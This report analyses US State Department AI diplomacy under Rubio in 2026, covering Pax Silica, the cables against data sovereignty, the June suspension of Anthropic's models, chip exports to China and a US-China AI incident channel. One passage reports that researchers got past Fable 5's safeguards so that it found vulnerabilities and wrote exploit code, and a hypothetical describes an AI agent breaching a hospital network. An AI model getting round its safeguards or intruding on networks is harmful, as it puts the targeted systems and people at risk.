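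Filipino critics had raised similar concerns in April. A farmers' organisation called the zone a "massive sellout", and a coalition of scientists and activists predicted that the country would supply nickel and copper while the valuable manufacturing stayed abroad. Ceferino Rodolfo, a trade undersecretary, argued that Pax Silica would bring those minerals into higher-value manufacturing. The outcome depends largely on which companies come to the zone and what they agree to make there. Left-wing groups also protested against Pax Silica before a summit of Southeast Asian leaders that Trump attended in November 2026, and a group that supports political prisoners condemned mass arrests by the police.

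### What Rubio told the embassies

The department also uses cables to promote American technology. On 18 February 2026 Rubio signed one ordering diplomats to lobby against foreign laws that regulate how American companies handle people's data. Such laws could interfere with AI services, according to *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CP24. The order continued the Biden administration's opposition to data localisation, but experts told Reuters it marked a return to a more confrontational approach.

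In the spring the department warned its diplomats about Chinese companies copying American models. A common method is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them, without needing the original's code. If China's cheap models owe some of their quality to American research, American companies are partly paying to develop the products they compete with abroad, though that argument may not persuade a foreign ministry choosing a model on price.

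By summer, foreign governments were asking U.S. diplomats whether Washington could take away the American AI it wanted them to buy.

### The June block

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the government sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to both. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

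The order covered any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It therefore applied to a German engineer living in California but not to an American living in Berlin. Stanciuc (2026), in *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears*, wrongly wrote that it barred "non-US residents", and others have wrongly described it as a block on users outside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the affected models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

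The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could do the same. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but it reported testing a range of models, including competitors'. Even if Anthropic was right about this method, officials had reason to worry about a model this good at hacking.

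The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Customers regained access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The company also promised government testers more early access to its most powerful models.

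The timing was awkward for State, because the EU joined Pax Silica while the block was in force and Helberg gave his speech against restriction five days before it ended. He did not answer The National's questions about Anthropic, but said the United States was managing the release of advanced models carefully so that friends and partners did not get attacked. A State Department representative said that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". The two goals can coexist, but the block, which was justified as protection, also shut out allies in June.

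### The "kill switch" cable

Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the cutoff showed that the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe, as Kerry reported.

Rubio replied in a cable to embassies worldwide dated 16 July, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The cable did not mention Anthropic or the June order. It said that pausing "narrow uses" of a powerful technology, or requiring a 30-day test before release, was not a kill switch, and that there was "no government 'magic button'". The 30-day test referred to the kind of testing in Trump's executive order of 2 June, which asked AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for cybersecurity checks.

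Rubio also told diplomats to fight "so-called 'digital sovereignty'". The cable defined this to include limits on American companies' access to markets, requirements to keep operations or data local, fees for using networks, and local rules on matters such as content moderation. Diplomats were to promote American AI products as the best available and describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and money. They were also to say that American companies could build independent infrastructure that would belong to the foreign customer.

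The cable is right about testing. A check before release delays a product for everyone, but it doesn't take away anything a hospital or ministry already depends on. The cable's description of a pause fits the June order badly. The government stopped every foreign national from using two whole models after their release, rather than pausing a narrow use. To do this it needed only a letter to the company, not a magic button.

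The United States still has the legal power behind that letter. Export control law lets the Commerce Department restrict technology by destination, use or type of user, including by nationality, and sanctions law lets the Treasury cut off named people and organisations. Chavez gives the example of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned him. Later reporting indicated that Microsoft had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service. No contract can override a sanctions order, but companies can make a cutoff slower and more visible. Microsoft, for example, has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service.

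The claim "It's yours" is therefore only partly true. A country that owns its data centre and holds its own encryption keys is safer than one that rents everything from an American company, but it may still need American chips, software updates and technical support.

European plans do not fully solve this problem either. In June the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort services into four levels of protection from foreign control and require public bodies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. The act aims to prevent any supplier from having a "kill switch" over such work, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. But a European-owned service that runs on American chips and models would still be exposed. Chavez thinks Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return, which is close to what Rubio told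 his diplomats to say. Kerry likewise argues that no country, including the United States or China, can build all of AI alone.

This gives Rubio a good argument about cost, but allies are worried about trust. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that he sympathised with the safety reasons for the June restrictions, but thought the cable's message would be hard to sell while the administration used tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as enemies. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said American threats against countries such as Denmark had created mistrust that rhetoric could not remove. She did not want Europe to build on access that could be "switched off overnight by a foreign government".

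A better answer would limit Washington's power to cut off partners. Chavez proposes that it cut off trusted partners only for listed reasons, such as diverting technology to banned users or stealing a model. Partners would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, and essential public services would keep running. He would test these rules in export deals and later put them into law. After the June block, G7 leaders reportedly discussed a similar idea, a channel for restoring access for vetted allies and companies. The United States has already made a promise to the Emirates about chips, so it could make one to Europeans about models. Rubio's talking points, as Reuters reported them, contained reassurance but no such commitment.

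In August the State Department was reportedly preparing a letter to press allies harder to pick a side, according to Fortune's *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026). Singapore and Kazakhstan, both members of Pax Silica, have already avoided that choice by also belonging to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promotes as its own AI forum.

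## Rubio on China: chips, competition and AI risk, to December 2026

Rubio's diplomats urge allies to choose American AI partly because he thinks the alternative is dependence on China. He has made that case himself since taking office, often when discussing other subjects, such as minerals or his department's budget. His public comments on AI risk have changed more than those on China. In January 2025 he told senators that AI might help his staff do more work, and by June 2026 he was telling them it could destabilise societies.

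### From the AI race to social risk

Rubio's early remarks on AI as Secretary were brief. AI came up in his talks with Greek foreign minister Giorgos Gerapetritis around the end of February 2025, according to Protothema's *Marco Rubio* (2025). That July he called winning the AI race nonnegotiable.

In February 2026 Rubio hosted 54 countries in Washington for a meeting on critical minerals and announced $30 billion in financing. He warned there against "a single-source monopoly that could deny us these things" in peacetime and war, IBTimes UK reported in *Marco Rubio Warns AI Destruction of White-Collar Careers* (2026). The same month he told the Munich Security Conference that Europe and the United States should renew their alliance through reindustrialisation, border control and "cutting-edge artificial intelligence". New Kerala's *We are part of one civilization* (2026) also reports that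 he proposed competing in the Global South while keeping up a dialogue with China. Four days later he signed the cable telling diplomats to lobby against foreign data laws, which gave Europeans reason to wonder what kind of partnership he meant.

On 2 June, Rubio defended his budget before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, argued that a Chinese lead in AI would harm the United States and its allies, and Rubio agreed. He called the United States "a global leader on AI" but said the lead was "not irreversible", and he presented Pax Silica as a way to protect it. He said no country could depend on another for 90% of anything critical to its economy.

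In the same testimony he argued for talking to Beijing. The two countries have the world's largest economies and most powerful militaries, so their governments "have to speak", according to IANS's *US must stay ahead of China in AI* (2026). He wanted a period of "strategic stability" but expected some disputes to last for decades. He had taken much the same view at his confirmation hearing.

His warning about jobs was newer. Rubio predicted that AI would hit white-collar work and called this a political issue that "could destabilise societies all over the world". He offered no policy to help the people affected, as IBTimes UK pointed out. The evidence for his worry is mixed. The World Economic Forum expects 92 million jobs to disappear by 2030 and 170 million new ones to appear, a net gain of 78 million. But Goldman Sachs data show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed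 jobs fell 16% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment among experienced workers in the same fields held steady. AI may not explain all of that fall, but if the pattern continues, a net gain in jobs will do little for young graduates who cannot find their first one.

A foreign ministry can do little about graduate unemployment, but hacking is closer to its work. Trump signed his order on cybersecurity checks for new AI models on the day Rubio testified.

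### Super intelligence and the Athens remarks

By the time Rubio next spoke about AI risk, in October, the administration had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". Trump praised "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations in September while other leaders pressed for stronger safeguards, according to Euronews' *ΟΗΕ* (2026). On 29 September he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the term for all AI. The order did not change the legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). On 8 October Trump said he would treat anyone who did not adopt the term as an enemy of the United States, iefimerida.gr reported in *Τραμπ* (2026).

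The new name makes official statements harder to interpret. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but the administration's term also covers ordinary chatbots. When an American official promises to lead the world in super intelligence, they may only mean selling more cloud services.

Rubio discussed AI at a press conference with Gerapetritis in Athens on 7 October, though energy took up more of the event, according to Skai.gr's *Ρούμπιο* (2026). In *Марко Рубио заявил о необходимости использовать преимущества ИИ в интересах США*, the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva paraphrased him as saying that the American government had to identify AI's potential benefits and risks, use the technology in ways that reduce or prevent the threats, and work out what role the state should have in regulating it.

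His host, Gerapetritis, had already given his answer at the UN two weeks earlier, when he called for a strong international framework with rules on licensing, supervision and penalties, and for an international body to monitor AI. He said nobody should be under the illusion that AI companies could regulate themselves, as Παπαδόπουλος reported in *Γεραπετρίτης στον ΟΗΕ* (2026). Greece had joined Pax Silica in June, so a government can evidently join the American supply chain and still want the kind of rules Washington opposes.

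Rubio's answer was much more cautious than his host's, but he treated regulation as an open question, which Vance had not done in Paris. This account is a foreign radio station's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence, and Rubio's next reported comments on AI were firmly about national interest. On 10 November, after a meeting of G7 foreign ministers in Paris, he said the United States would often disagree with other countries, including China, because it put Americans first. "We don't work for the global order," he said, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

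### The dispute over selling chips

Rubio has said much less in public about whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs many of the best.

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the revenue pays for American research. They also think Chinese developers who build their systems around Nvidia's chips and software will find it hard to switch, while a ban would push them towards Huawei and give it the customers it needs to improve. Opponents reply that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else, and that every chip sold helps them train better models, which China's armed forces may use.

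Some evidence supports the opponents' claim about scarcity. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects that losing this access completely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

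The argument about dependence assumes that Beijing would slow its own chip industry if American chips were available. If Beijing would subsidise Huawei regardless, as Rubio's Senate work on "Made in China 2025" gives him reason to expect, sales would help Chinese developers now without keeping them as customers later. But at his confirmation hearing, Rubio made much the same argument about Huawei's equipment that supporters of chip sales make about Nvidia.

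The Wall Street Journal reported that before Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, Rubio was among the senior officials who advised against letting Nvidia sell China a version of its newest chips. Trump did not approve the sale, but in December he said Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

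Helberg, who reports to Rubio, has publicly defended the approved exports, so the State Department has publicly supported selling some advanced chips to China, whatever Rubio advised in private. The two men do not necessarily disagree, because Rubio reportedly objected to a newer generation of chips, and an official could reasonably oppose selling those but accept the H200 as a compromise.

### The Nvidia inquiry

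In 2026 attention shifted to chips that may have reached China without approval. Investigators and members of Congress have focused partly on Alice Huang, a former executive at a major Nvidia customer based in Singapore, who had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). Her company allegedly passed Nvidia chips to China, and some American officials believe she cooperated with Chinese intelligence. US intelligence does not show her passing on information, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Nvidia has told US govt it will cooperate as Rubio demands accountability* (2026). Jensen Huang says he never gave her secrets and did not believe she was a Chinese operative.

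Much of what is known about Rubio's role comes from leaks. The New York Times reported that he wrote a classified memo earlier in 2026 indicating that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang, potentially as an asset. It also reported that he briefed Trump on the intelligence in May, on the Air Force One flight to China. Jensen Huang then joined the visit to Beijing at Trump's invitation. Forster (2026) collected these reports in *Rubio’s Fury Behind Closed Doors Exposed After Trump Defied Him*.

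Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vance lobbied for his return. The White House assured the board that the administration would not treat Huang as a national security risk. Rubio did not join the lobbying, and his allies told CBS News that he had privately voiced concern about it and was angry that Huang was reinstated. When a reporter asked Rubio on 23 November whether the reinstatement was a security risk, he did not answer.

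Rubio broke his silence on the reinstatement on 1 December, calling it a "corporate matter" that had "nothing to do" with him, according to CBS News' *Rubio says he had no involvement with Jensen Huang's reinstatement* (2026). He also said he remained focused on national security, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio says he had no role in Jensen Huang's Nvidia reinstatement* (2026). His claim that he was not involved is consistent with reports that he stayed out of the lobbying. His description of the reinstatement as a corporate matter is hard to accept, because the president personally intervened in the decision and has claimed credit for it.

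The next day, at a NATO meeting in Brussels, Rubio declined to discuss Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with lawmakers, but said that if restricted chips had reached the wrong companies or countries, "we need to know how that happened so it can never happen again". He wanted someone held accountable, though he considered prevention more important, according to B.T.'s *Rubio kræver ansvarspålæggelse, hvis Nvidia-chips er endt i Kina* (2026). He also said Nvidia had promised the government its full cooperation.

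Rubio qualified his statement with "if". On 3 December, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the company had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

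Most criticism of the government has focused on the Commerce Department. Critics ask whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's friendship with Jensen Huang and ties to Chinese companies weakened oversight, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen blames his department in *TIMELINE*. Senators planned to question him about the sales, Scripps News reported in *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

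Commerce has since tightened the rules. Four days after Jensen Huang's resignation, Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that the department had completed a new regulation. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that since 19 November companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule addresses rented computing power rather than smuggled hardware. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) described a wider debate over whether Washington does enough to keep advanced chips from China.

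### How far Rubio has resisted

The leaks suggest that Rubio resists Trump's chip policy from within, but some of them deserve caution. His allies described his anger to reporters after an embarrassing decision, amid speculation that he might leave early to prepare for a 2028 presidential run. He has denied that he plans to, but people close to a possible candidate still have an interest in distancing him from the decision. The memo is better evidence because he reportedly wrote it months before the resignation, when he had much less to gain from it politically.

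Even if every report is accurate, Rubio shares some responsibility for the policy, especially as national security adviser. He has not publicly opposed the approved sales, and he called the reinstatement a corporate matter when he could have said it worried him.

Rubio may have had good reason to stay quiet, since an adviser who attacks the president in public will probably lose the chance to argue the next case. Private advice from Rubio and others seems to have worked in autumn 2025. It worked less well in 2026, when Trump reportedly heard the warning about Alice Huang and took Jensen Huang to Beijing anyway. Rubio seems to have dissented on particular decisions while publicly supporting the overall policy.

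### AI risk in talks with China

US and Chinese officials had discussed AI risk before Rubio took office. They met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The subject returned under Trump in September 2026, when he and Xi agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described a dialogue between the two governments on the technology. Even so, in the middle of that month Trump was dismissing worries about AI that European and Chinese leaders took seriously, as Euronews reported in *Ο «Hoax buster» Τραμπ απορρίπτει τις ανησυχίες για την IA* (2026).

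An alert channel requires much less of governments than a treaty, because neither side would have to accept limits on the models it builds. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test that went wrong. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. The two governments would still need to agree on what counts as an incident, and each would have to admit embarrassing failures to its main rival. Each would also have to take the other's calls during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

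AI was one of the main topics when the G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November, alongside Ukraine, Iran and energy, according to *Rubio will discuss Iran, Ukraine, AI and more with G7 allies* (Lee, 2026). Reporters asked Rubio afterwards whether Washington and Beijing had seriously discussed AI guardrails since their presidents last met. He said there had been conversations at a technical level and that each side had heard the other's perspective, "but we don't have anything to announce on it". IANS reported that he called the talks "a work in progress" and thought the two presidents should raise AI at their next summit. He also expected Asia-Pacific leaders and the G20 to discuss it.

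Rubio's answer does not mean the alert channel had collapsed. The reporters asked about guardrails, which could include limits on what companies build or how armies use AI, and two governments can warn each other about accidents without agreeing on such limits. But if the channel was already working, he passed up an obvious chance to mention it.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen later that month, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China would gain time to catch up if shared rules slowed American companies, but Xi's concern about safety may still be sincere.

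Trump has accepted some safeguards at home. On 29 September he signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, and six of the companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. His objection in Shenzhen was to international rules, which Kratsios had also opposed at the UN a year earlier.

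It remains unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting advanced the alert channel, or whether State, Treasury or the White House leads it. Bessent's public role suggests that Treasury matters at least as much as State, and Rubio's comments on the technical talks suggested that he was not running them. Who leads will affect what the channel can do. Treasury officials know the trade negotiations with China well but would need help from technical and intelligence agencies to judge whether a strange intrusion was an accident or an attack.
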